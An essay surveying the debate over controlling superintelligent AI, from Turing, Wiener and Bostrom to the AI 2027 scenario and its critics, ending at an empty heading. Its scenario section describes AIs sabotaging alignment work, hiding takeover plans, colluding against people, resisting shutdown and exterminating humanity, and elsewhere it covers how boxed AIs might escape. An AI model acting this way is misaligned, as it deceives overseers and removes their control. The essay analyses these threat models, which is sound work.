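# Whether humanity can ever control a superintelligent AI: the worst case and the arguments for and against it

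## What controlling a superintelligence would mean

Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical AI that far surpasses the best humans in practically every intellectual field, a definition the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Breadth matters as much as skill in this definition. Programs beat the best human players at chess and Go years ago, but none of them could draft a contract or run a laboratory. Some researchers argue that humanity will probably never be able to control a superintelligence. Others expect research to make control possible, and still others reject the assumptions about AI behind the worry. Doubts about control go back at least to 1951, when the mathematician Alan Turing raised them on British radio.

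### The basic terms

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, defines superintelligence slightly more strictly than Bostrom does. In *The Problem* (2024), it uses the term for AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. These definitions don't specify what the superiority would consist of. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind that merely runs very fast, from strong superhumanity, a mind of a different quality. He doubted that speed alone would bring a mind close to strong superhumanity, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight.

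One route to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones still. MIRI gives several reasons to expect this loop to run quickly. Software is easier to redesign than a brain, and giving an AI ten times the computing power sometimes only requires connecting ten times as many chips. MIRI's best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that went from no knowledge of Go to better than any human player in three days. But AI research lacks the fixed rules and clear winner of a Go game, so the example is better evidence that machines can pass the human level quickly than that they will do so in science.

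The control problem is how people can stay safely in charge of a system more capable than they are while still benefiting from it. This wording follows Yampolskiy's *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which collects more than thirty published definitions before giving its own. Requiring a benefit rules out the trivial answer of isolating the machine completely. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) points out that people could seal it inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, but would then get nothing from having built it.

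Bostrom treats the control problem as a version of the principal-agent problem in economics, in which one party (the principal) needs another (the agent) to act in its interest. Employers handle this partly by watching what employees do. Bostrom thinks observation is not enough with a superintelligence, because a capable system whose goals differed from its developers' could behave well for as long as they were testing it.

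Alignment means making an AI pursue what its makers or users intend. Yampolskiy quotes a formal definition from a researcher named Worley, in which a human and an AI both rank a set of choices. The AI is aligned with the human over that set if, whenever the human ranks one option at least as high as another, the AI does too. The AI may still have preferences about things the human is indifferent to. Worley saw that the definition assumes the human's ranking is consistent, and humanity as a whole may not have a consistent ranking. An AI could also satisfy the definition without anyone being able to tell. Worley added a second requirement, that the human must know enough about the AI to believe it shares the human's values.

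Loss of control has stricter and looser definitions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) defines it as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A company's failure to stop a runaway program for one afternoon might meet the European definition but would not meet the report's. The argument about superintelligence concerns the stricter sense, in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace the system.

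Permanent loss of control need not mean extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) lists irreversible outcomes ranging from dystopias to the complete marginalisation of humanity. Loss of control also doesn't require a hostile machine. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, includes cases in which people passively cede control as well as cases in which AI systems actively undermine it.

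### Two classes of control methods

Bostrom sorted the proposed methods into two classes, and most later writers have kept his division. Capability control limits what an AI can do. Motivation control, which Bostrom calls "motivation selection", shapes what the AI wants so that it does not try to cause harm. Each class has four sub-classes. Alfonseca and colleagues list them in a table, which is shown below with added examples.

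| Class | Method | How it would work | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability control | Boxing | Restrict the AI's physical contact with the world and the information that passes in or out | Let the AI answer only yes or no |
| Capability control | Incentives | Make cooperation the AI's best course | Pay it in cryptographic rewards that it cannot award itself |
| Capability control | Stunting | Hold down the AI's abilities | Run it on inferior hardware or give it poor data |
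| Capability control | Tripwires | Shut the AI down automatically if it crosses a boundary | Leave out bait that only a dangerous system would take |
| Motivation control | Direct specification | Program ethical principles into the AI | Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics |
| Motivation control | Domesticity | Teach the AI to keep within narrow limits | Give it no aim beyond answering questions |
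| Motivation control | Indirect normativity | Give the AI a procedure for finding good rules, instead of the rules | Have it work out what people would wish if they knew more and thought faster |
| Motivation control | Augmentation | Start from a system that is already benign and make it smarter | Add AI to a human brain |

Bostrom himself discussed at length how these methods fail. A boxed AI has to communicate with someone to be useful, and whoever reads its answers is open to persuasion. An AI working for rewards may not trust its operators to deliver them. A stunted AI has to be weak enough to be safe but capable enough to be useful. Limiting its information may not work, because a strong AI may infer a great deal from very little. Direct specification fails when an AI follows its instructions too literally. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, an AI told to maximise happiness destroys all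 life on Earth and runs fast computer simulations of happy thoughts, without ever deviating from its goal.

Yampolskiy reports general agreement that capability control is at best a temporary measure. *Superintelligence 13*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives one reason. Confining an AI or limiting its abilities does not restrain the next developer, who may be less careful and build an unrestricted system that would overtake the restricted one. The post adds that this argument may be too pessimistic, since a restricted AI might still do enough useful work to help people reach a more stable situation.

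Bostrom wants either kind of method in place before an AI becomes superintelligent. According to a summary of his chapter published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the AI could afterwards hold a decisive advantage over people, who might then be unable to impose any limit on it.

### "Never" and "not in time"

That deadline makes it easy to confuse two different claims. Someone who says that we will never have the tools to control a superintelligence may mean that no such tools can exist, or that they could exist but will not be ready when the first superintelligence arrives.

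Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is the main proponent of the first claim. He points out that nobody has shown the control problem to be solvable even in principle, although computer scientists normally check whether a problem belongs to a known unsolvable class before investing in solving it. He argues that this one is unsolvable and that people can at best make AI safer, not completely safe. Alfonseca and colleagues similarly conclude from the theory of computation that total containment is impossible in principle. Both results depend on a demanding standard, and a critic can accept that perfect safety is out of reach but question whether people need it. Yampolskiy answers that partial safety is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake.

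The main proponents of the second claim are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and the institute itself. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky objects to calling the problem impossible, because that is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of, and a single success would refute it. He thought that a solution probably exists but that people will not find it before they need it. MIRI later took a similar position. It expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding and methods, but holds that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert this.

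The claim that control is impossible and the claim that it will come too late call for different evidence. A proof would bear on the first, as would one working method that scaled to any level of intelligence. The second can be judged without either, because it depends on how fast AI capabilities grow, how fast safety research moves, and whether governments or companies can change either speed. Delaying superintelligence would be very valuable if control is merely late, but if control is impossible, extra years of research do not help and the only safe course is not to build a superintelligence.

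The two main replies are that research can succeed and that the premises are wrong. Some supporters of the first reply expect to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, while others want to build AI on different principles so that it is safe from the start. *Superintelligence 13* quotes two early versions of the second reply. Brian Clegg, reviewing Bostrom's book, thought the book paid too little attention to ways of cutting an AI's power, if necessary by shutting down the power station. The technology writer Kevin Kelly called unwanted AI decisions an engineering problem, to be fixed by changing the algorithms, and found it very hard to imagine how an AI would come to lock its makers out.

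### The doubt from Turing to Vinge

The idea behind Clegg's power station dates back at least to 1951. That year, Turing allowed that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", a remark quoted by Wilks (2019) in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*. Even then, Turing thought, we would feel greatly humbled as a species. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*, he raised the prospect that machines would take control, and referred to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that the machines in the novel never take control.

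An off switch helps only if people realise in time that they should use it. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised this problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). His example was a checkers program that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the man who had programmed it. He granted that people might eventually be able to understand the behaviour of any machine they could build. But because a machine works faster than people can follow, their understanding, and with it their criticism, may come long after the machine has finished its task.

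A switch is then of little use, because the operator does not know when to press it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he can no longer sense his body's position. He also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He concluded, in an early statement of the alignment problem, that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one we really desire.

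This argument is mostly about time, but in the same article Wiener comes closer to saying that control is never possible. He wrote that slaveholders wanted slaves who were both intelligent and obedient, and that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together."

The statistician I. J. Good was more hopeful. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined it as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion." The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Good relied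 on the machine to supply the method of control, which is circular if taken strictly, because people would have to trust its advice before they could control it.

Vinge quoted Good's passage in 1993 and thought that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He was replying to the engineer Eric Drexler, who held that people could surround superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers and use their results safely. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical" and asked readers to imagine being confined to their own house, with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Ten years for the prisoner would be about five minutes for the masters. Vinge argued that the prisoner would sooner or later come up with helpful advice that incidentally led to freedom.

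He made a different argument against built-in rules, based on competition. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so people competing with each other would favour the more dangerous model. This argument leaves open whether safe machines are possible but predicts that people will not choose them, so it would hold even if Drexler were right about the engineering.

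### Where AI stood in 2026

The AI systems of 2026 fell short of what these writers had in mind. In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described early signs of the relevant abilities, at levels too low to enable loss of control. It said a loss-of-control scenario would require AI systems that can undermine human control, tend to use that ability harmfully, and are deployed in settings that give them the opportunity. It also noted that experts disagreed widely about how likely such a scenario is. In August *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cited evidence that existing systems had used their limited ability to undermine control in certain scenarios. It treated this as evidence about component abilities, not as a sign that current systems could cause a full loss of control. Its near-term concern was that systems with frontier-level skill in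 cyberattack, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, could power agents that carry out cyber operations entirely on their own, and it recommended studying and monitoring such systems continuously.

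## What the worst case assumes, and why some reject it

The worst case is a self-improving superintelligence whose goals conflict with ours. No such system exists, so the details come from scenarios. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) follow a fictional American company called OpenBrain almost month by month. In one of the scenario's two endings, called "race," almost everyone on Earth dies in mid-2030. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They did not mean the dates as firm predictions. When they published the scenario, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for human-level general AI to arrive, but their median estimates were somewhat later. They also consider everything after 2026 much less grounded than what comes before.

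### From automated research to extinction

OpenBrain focuses on AI that can do AI research, because automating its own research is the quickest way to pull ahead of its American and Chinese rivals. In early 2026 its model Agent-1 makes the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster. By March 2027 the company runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times human speed. This makes progress only four times as fast, because of bottlenecks elsewhere and diminishing returns to programming. By September 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about fifty times faster than a person, make a year's worth of progress every week, and in December the company has a superintelligence.

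Nobody at OpenBrain intends Agent-4 to have its own goals. But its training mostly rewards success at hard tasks, and cannot distinguish honest answers from ones that only look honest, except on a narrow range of checkable questions. Agent-4 ends up driven to continue AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown, with almost no concern for people. It does not try to escape, and the company already trusts it with more and more work, including designing its successor.

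OpenBrain nearly stops it. Agent-3, which checks the newer model, finds that Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when random noise is added, as if it had been using part of its ability for sabotage. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also pick up signs of deception and takeover plans. This evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In the other ending, which branches off at this vote, people remain in control.

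Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 around a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 wins over the committee and later the government by ordinary means, such as good advice, useful products, lobbying and traded favours. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the story would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, and they avoid claiming that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. In the story, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their own future.

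During 2028, people hand Agent-5 much of the economy and the military. It convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, while China's AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones without the usual red tape, where robots help build factories that make more robots. By the end of the year, these zones produce a million robots a month. Meanwhile, the two AIs have secretly agreed to support each other against the humans. In 2029, they propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, replaces them both. The governments believe it will serve America and China, but it inherits the goals of the two old AIs.

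By then most diseases have cures, poverty has ended, and people live on a luxurious basic income. When the robot economy runs out of room, Consensus-1 finds the remaining humans in its way. It releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly through major cities, waits until they have infected almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill most of the survivors.

### Six assumptions

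The individual events matter less than the assumptions that make them possible. There are six.

| Assumption | In *AI 2027* | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Capability grows far past ours | By mid-2028 Agent-5 is far beyond the best humans in every field | Research slows down near the human level |
| One system or bloc dominates | OpenBrain leads alone, and the American and Chinese AIs later join forces | Several comparable AIs hold each other in check |
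| Its goals conflict with ours by default | Ordinary training gives Agent-4 drives that nobody chose | Ordinary training gives AIs acceptable goals |
| Capability becomes power despite human defences | Governments hand over factories and weapons, and nobody stops the pandemic | Institutions withhold power, or the defences hold |
| Failure is permanent | After 2027 nobody can take control back | People notice early failures and recover |
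| Losing control is a disaster | Consensus-1 kills almost everyone | The AI in charge treats people well |

In support of the first assumption, MIRI points out that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. This speed, like AlphaGo Zero's rise past human players in three days, makes it doubtful that the human level is a natural ceiling, but it is little evidence of how far above that level AI will get. The AI company Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of losing control. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make an argument that doesn't depend on runaway self-improvement. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which AI Frontiers outlines in *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they suggest that an AI no cleverer than a moderately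 gifted genius would still beat us, because it could copy itself almost instantly, think much faster than people and work around the clock.

The worst case may also depend less on a single leader than it seems to. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo and colleagues' group, dropped that assumption in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) because several companies seemed to be competing closely for the lead at the start of 2026. In its scenario, two rivals are only one month behind OpenBrain. Competition between AIs protects people only if at least one of the AIs has reason to side with them. Even *AI 2027* has two rival superintelligences, but their rivalry does not help people because each gains more from a deal with the other than from fighting.

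The third assumption has the longest argument behind it, which concerns what training rewards. The fourth concerns how the AI would act in the physical world. According to AI Frontiers, Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to start by paying or blackmailing people to act for it, then to gain leverage by hacking critical infrastructure, and finally to control robots. They cite Truth Terminal, an AI with an account on the social network X, which came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency after asking its audience for money to hire a server. This is a real case of software acquiring wealth, but the money came from willing donors, which is very different from taking it against resistance.

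Many who share this view also expect technology to favour attackers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls this expectation a critical factor in the extinction risk. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) disputes it for the biological attack that kills everyone in the AI 2027 scenario. It describes measures against airborne disease that would stop even measles from spreading, and argues that real-time sequencing of viruses would make it hard for any weapon to spread unnoticed. A world that is building nanobots by 2030 could presumably afford such measures. But by then Consensus-1, the scenario's AI, has no rival and has captured governments and the media, so it could neglect or disable those measures before it attacked. The objection is much stronger against an early attack, while people still run their own defences.

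Permanence follows from the fourth assumption if the AI is capable enough. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a school of thought holding that switching on a superintelligence before solving alignment is irreversible, because the system would stop anyone from replacing it or changing its goals. In *AI 2027*, however, people get a warning while they can still act on it, so the race ending depends on a human decision as well as on the six assumptions about AI. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions that the book leaves open: what happens before the first superhuman AI, how hard alignment is, and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

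### Why Yampolskiy studies the hardest case

Yampolskiy restricts his analysis to recursively self-improving superintelligence, the variant of the control problem that he considers hardest. He compares this choice to worst-case analysis in computational complexity, cryptography and risk management, where researchers study the worst case to learn the minimum that a complete solution will require. Another advantage is that a method that could control a self-improving superintelligence could control anything weaker.

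Even if Yampolskiy's impossibility claim is correct, it covers only the hardest version of the problem, and some methods may still work on easier ones. In route planning, for example, no known method can quickly find the shortest tour through every possible set of cities, but software has found provably shortest tours through thousands of cities. Yampolskiy's own example is a tic-tac-toe program, which people can check line by line and control completely. He grants that some kinds of control may be possible in some situations, and leaves the average and easy cases to future work.

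To apply the worst case to our own future, Yampolskiy adds that advancing technology will eventually force us to face the hardest version of the control problem, and that we may have several attempts at the easier versions but only one at this one. His conclusion depends heavily on the first claim, which is a forecast about technology and human choices that no theorem can establish. The forecast would be false if AI stopped improving well short of superintelligence, or if people built only systems they could control. It would also matter less if work on easier versions produced the methods for the hardest one, and Yampolskiy himself says such work could build up a toolbox of safety mechanisms.

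His comparison with cryptography shows both the strength and the limit of the method. Cryptographers plan for the worst because an opponent will search for the weakest point in their system. A misaligned superintelligence would do the same, so anyone who has to contain one should plan for the worst too. But companies and governments, not such an opponent, decide which AI systems to build, and they could choose weaker or narrower ones.

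The usual answer is that competition takes the choice away. Vinge made this argument in 1993, and the 6–4 vote in *AI 2027* dramatises it. Yampolskiy quotes a related argument, presented as a theorem by its original writer, that even if somebody proved an advanced AI safe, others could remove its safety properties or develop an AI without any, and distribute the result so widely that nobody could recall it. The worst case requires that an unsafe AI would overpower existing safe systems, which this argument does not show.

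Yampolskiy also assumes a single superintelligence, and here his inference is valid. He holds that several AIs are harder to make safe than one, so if people cannot make one safe, they cannot make several safe either. A critic would have to deny that several are harder, for example by arguing that AIs of similar strength could expose each other's deceptions.

### Extinction, suffering and tyranny

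The AI that is hardest to control isn't necessarily the most harmful, since an uncontrollable one could do us little harm and one that obeyed every order could do terrible harm. Yampolskiy notes that researchers traditionally treat extinction as the worst possible outcome, and that this leaves out both a future full of suffering, which some people would consider worse than extinction, and a superintelligence that somebody has designed to be malevolent. His own worst case covers neither, because it concerns systems that are flawed by accident.

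He also says that losing control need not mean an existential catastrophe. He illustrates the possible kinds of control with a self-driving car and its passenger. Under explicit control, the car stops as soon as the passenger tells it to, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it responds to the same order by pulling over at the first safe place. Under what he calls aligned control, it infers from the order that the passenger probably wants a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at a gym without being told to, because it predicts that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

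The passenger at the gym has lost control and may be healthier for it. Whether humanity should accept such an arrangement is a question of values. In *Freedom, AI, and God* (2025), cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Morgan Luck argues that domination by a friendly super-AI might not be so bad. Someone who values self-government for its own sake would disagree, even if everyone lived comfortably. In *AI 2027*, people live very comfortably in early 2030, but their position is already hopeless. Without control, they cannot correct the AI if its friendliness proves false or temporary.

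Yampolskiy argues that keeping people in control of an AI may be unsafe, because they can give it contradictory or openly malicious orders. If the AI decides instead, people have no control. He concludes that neither arrangement provides both control and safety. This standard is stricter than many definitions of the control problem, because it requires protection from the controllers as well as from the machine.

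The danger grows if very few people control the AI. In *AI 2027*, the White House worries that OpenBrain has become too powerful and that the company's aims, apart from the AI's own goals, may differ from those of the United States. An AI that reliably obeyed one company or ruler would solve the control problem for those people but leave everyone else at their mercy. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists another way people could cause a catastrophe, with AI making it much easier for bad actors to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that even an aligned system could contribute to a catastrophe if competition takes influence away from those who do not put gaining power first.

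These dangers can call for opposite remedies. Confining advanced AI to one closely guarded project might make a rogue system less likely but a tyranny more likely. Giving everyone access to it spreads power widely but also gives terrorists access. The six assumptions don't help with this choice because they concern only what happens when AI escapes everyone's control.

### AI as a normal technology

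The best-known critics of the worst case reject its picture of AI altogether. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor place AI among general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without needing drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Their use of the word includes technologies that transform the world, as electricity did.

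Narayanan and Kapoor's central distinction is between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is how far it can change the world. They argue that people became powerful through tools rather than raw intelligence, since our brains are much the same as those of our distant ancestors, who could not fly or cure infections. They see AI as one more tool that adds to what people can do, and regard superintelligence as ["incoherent as usually conceptualized"]. They accept that AI will become more capable, but deny that it must become more powerful as a result, because people decide what it has access to.

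This objection exposes a weakness in *AI 2027*. People chose to give Agent-5 almost everything it controls before 2029, including the company's computers, its own monitoring system and a place in the military. Narayanan and Kapoor list ordinary safeguards that could interrupt this handover at many points. Auditing and monitoring check what a system does. Fail-safes and circuit breakers stop it when something goes wrong. Under the principle of least privilege, a system receives only the access its current task requires. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. Most of these measures do not require knowing what an AI wants.

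They also expect AI's effects to come more slowly. A new AI method has to become a product, and organisations then have to change how they work and satisfy regulators before it has much effect. In slides on the essay, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to take decades. On catastrophic risk, he writes that "we have work to do but we're on track." Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no threshold of capability triggers sudden impacts. If they are right, people will have time to learn from smaller failures, and the first and fifth assumptions become much weaker.

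Their policy follows from uncertainty about which picture is true. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from many kinds of harm. Restricting AI to a few trusted companies, by contrast, creates single points of failure and concentrates power.

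In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan defended this view against the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson accepted their account of AI's slow effects on jobs, but thought its risks abnormal because dangerous abilities can emerge that even the developers did not expect. He argued that this could justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that such action tends to respond to harms that have not yet happened, restrict people who are not responsible for them, and bypass normal democratic procedure. They argued that the more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be.

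They also compared AI with nuclear weapons. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken international inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military force, and it was enforceable only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argued that AI has no such physical bottleneck and that adversaries can match the most advanced systems within months. Restrictions would constantly weaken, so they would gain little time despite their serious drawbacks. They made an exception for milder measures, such as testing models before release, which could give defenders time to prepare.

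In the same essay, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker does not have to wait for slow organisations to adopt AI. For misuse, their argument therefore depends on whether defenders or attackers gain more from a new capability. Among AIs acting on their own, slow adoption would obstruct Agent-5, which gains power by being useful to institutions, but not one that stole money, hired accomplices and broke into computers, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. The normal-technology view relies on strong defences against that kind of AI, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in them.

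### Doubts about runaway intelligence and hostile goals

The philosopher David Thorstad attacks the first assumption more directly in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that the claim of runaway growth in intelligence is extraordinary and that its supporters have not produced evidence to match. Good ideas become harder to find as a field matures. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual rate came to require about eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A process also moves only as fast as its slowest part, so faster programming helps little if experiments or chip factories cannot keep up. And exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example at chess.

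Kokotajlo and colleagues accept much of this. Their 50,000 tireless programmers only quadruple the speed of progress, and they calculate that AI researchers working a hundred times faster than people would reach in a few weeks the limits that people would reach in five to ten years. The disagreement is about where those limits are. Self-improvement would produce very good AI scientists but no superintelligence if the limits are not far above the best human researchers, whereas a brief burst of progress would be enough if they are far above. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter in August 2026, reports early evidence from two case studies, but such evidence shows how far automation has come, not where the limits are. Thorstad's argument also does not address Yudkowsky and Soares's fear of an AI that is only as clever as a human genius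 but exists in thousands of fast copies.

Yann LeCun, who shared computer science's Turing Award for his work on neural networks, doubts the first and third assumptions. He does not expect large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, to lead to human-level intelligence. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. Evolution gave people drives for survival and status because those drives helped our ancestors reproduce. Machines did not evolve that way, so LeCun and Zador think they will have such drives only if we build them in.

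*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* restates the usual reply that an AI has a better chance of achieving its goals, whatever they are, if it survives and has more power and resources. It need not crave power or be conscious to seek it. This answers LeCun and Zador's point about evolved drives, but only for an AI that persistently pursues large goals over a long time. An AI that does one limited task and stops would have little use for more power. The real disagreement is over whether training will produce the persistent kind, which can't be settled by the biology of dominance.

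### What the critics of normal technology reply

Narayanan and Kapoor's opponents mainly dispute the inference that AI will be safe because change will be slow. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls it "deeply wrong" to see AI as a mere tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. It argues that a technology can spread gradually and still differ in kind from earlier ones. The post accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, but for the opposite reason. It argues that because AI is not normal, it would be too dangerous for the West to slow down its defences while adversaries speed up their attacks.

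*Existential and/or Normal Technology* questions how slow the change will be. Profit and the race between America and China give people reasons to remove obstacles to adoption. The special economic zones in *AI 2027* show what that might look like, though they are fictional and so aren't evidence of how governments would behave. The limits on the speed of adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on are partly rules, which governments can repeal faster than they can build factories.

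Narayanan's own forecasts raise a more awkward objection. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* discusses an interview in which he seems to foresee chief executives relying on AI for most or all of the big decisions in running a company, and asks how anyone could call such AI normal. The forecast also bears on the distinction between capability and power, because an executive who always follows an AI's advice keeps the legal authority but hands over the decisions, without the AI having to seize anything. Agent-5 gains its influence in the same way. Least privilege would have to limit not only which computers an AI can enter but also whose advice people follow, which no engineering safeguard does.

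*Why did you pick this setup?*, a note on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes a version of the catastrophe that begins in the kind of world Narayanan and Kapoor describe. AI improves gradually, without a breakthrough, and spreads through the economy while people patch each problem as it appears. This works for a long time, until one day AIs acting together gain the ability to cut humanity out. In this story, people can't judge the danger from their long record of successful patches, because the AIs had no prospect of success until then. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people keep strengthening their defences over the same period, so the AIs may never gain that ability.

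### Multiplying the premises

The worst case requires all six assumptions to be true, so small doubts about each can add up to a large doubt about the whole. Suppose the assumptions are independent, meaning that the truth of one doesn't affect the probability of the others. If someone considers each one 80% likely, the chance that all six hold is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. At 95% each, it is about 74%, and at 50% each, it is less than 2%. Two people who find every assumption plausible can therefore disagree sharply about the conclusion.

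But the assumptions are probably not independent. An AI that far surpassed us would find it easier to turn its abilities into power, and with enough power it could easily make its position permanent. The correct method is to estimate how likely each assumption is if the previous ones are true. Someone who gives the first assumption 80%, and each of the other five 95% on that basis, gets 62% for all six together. However correlated the assumptions are, the combined probability can't exceed that of the least likely one, so if each is 80% likely on its own, the maximum is 80%. The correlation also means that if AI capability levels off near ours, the case for several of the other assumptions weakens.

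The worst case may also not need all six assumptions. The AI Futures Project describes a scenario with no single dominant company, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI as clever as a human genius would be enough. Removing the assumptions of far greater capability and a single dominant bloc leaves four, and if each has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is 41%. But removing an assumption may make the others less likely. For example, an AI at the level of a human genius would have more trouble overcoming our defences than one far above it.

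Yudkowsky and Soares mainly reply that multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability of one path, while they are predicting an outcome. *Resources for Part II* says that their own scenario is not a prediction, and that a few plausible choices are enough to make any particular story very unlikely. They consider the outcome predictable because so many paths lead to it. They compare this to a chess game between a human and the program Stockfish, where nobody can say which moves Stockfish will make but everyone knows it will win.

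The chess comparison needs care because chess players start with the same pieces, while people start out controlling the power stations, armies and computers. A weaker player with enough extra pieces can beat a better one, and the fourth assumption is about how an AI would overcome people's advantage. The two scenarios also end more similarly than the argument suggests. SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the book's story of Sable, an AI built by a company called Galvanic, and AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that the story leads to a global pandemic in several waves. Good defences against disease would therefore weaken both stories. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Sable has many other options.

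Extra paths raise the total probability only where they avoid a shared assumption. Three independent paths with a 26% chance each would give a 60% chance that at least one succeeds. But every path in *Why did you pick this setup?* ends with very capable AIs whose goals differ from ours, so all of them would fail if training reliably produced acceptable goals. The argument from many paths is weakest for the third assumption and strongest for the fourth, since an AI blocked from robots might still use money or persuasion.

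The multiplication can also start from the ways humanity might survive. *AI Survival Stories*, by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne (2025), sets out four. Scientific barriers could keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people could ban the research. Failing that, AI could have goals that keep it from destroying us, or people could reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Extinction requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of succeeding when the others have failed, the probability of extinction is about 6%. If each has only a 10% chance, it rises to 66%. The answer depends heavily on the starting numbers, which nobody has a good way of measuring.

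Published estimates of the risk also vary. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10–20%. MIRI quotes him as suggesting 10% over the next twenty years, but also as saying in 2024 that he thought the existential threat was above 50%. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. A sympathetic reviewer in *Book Review* accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis but would add "probably" before "dies". Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that such probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy.

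Sceptics cannot rely on the multiplication either, because a 26% chance of extinction would be intolerable. Reducing it to 1% takes much more than mild doubt about every step. If five independent assumptions each have an 80% chance of being true, the sixth can have only about a 3% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor try to reject one assumption that firmly when they claim that people can stop capability from turning into power.

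## Proofs that no general test for safety exists

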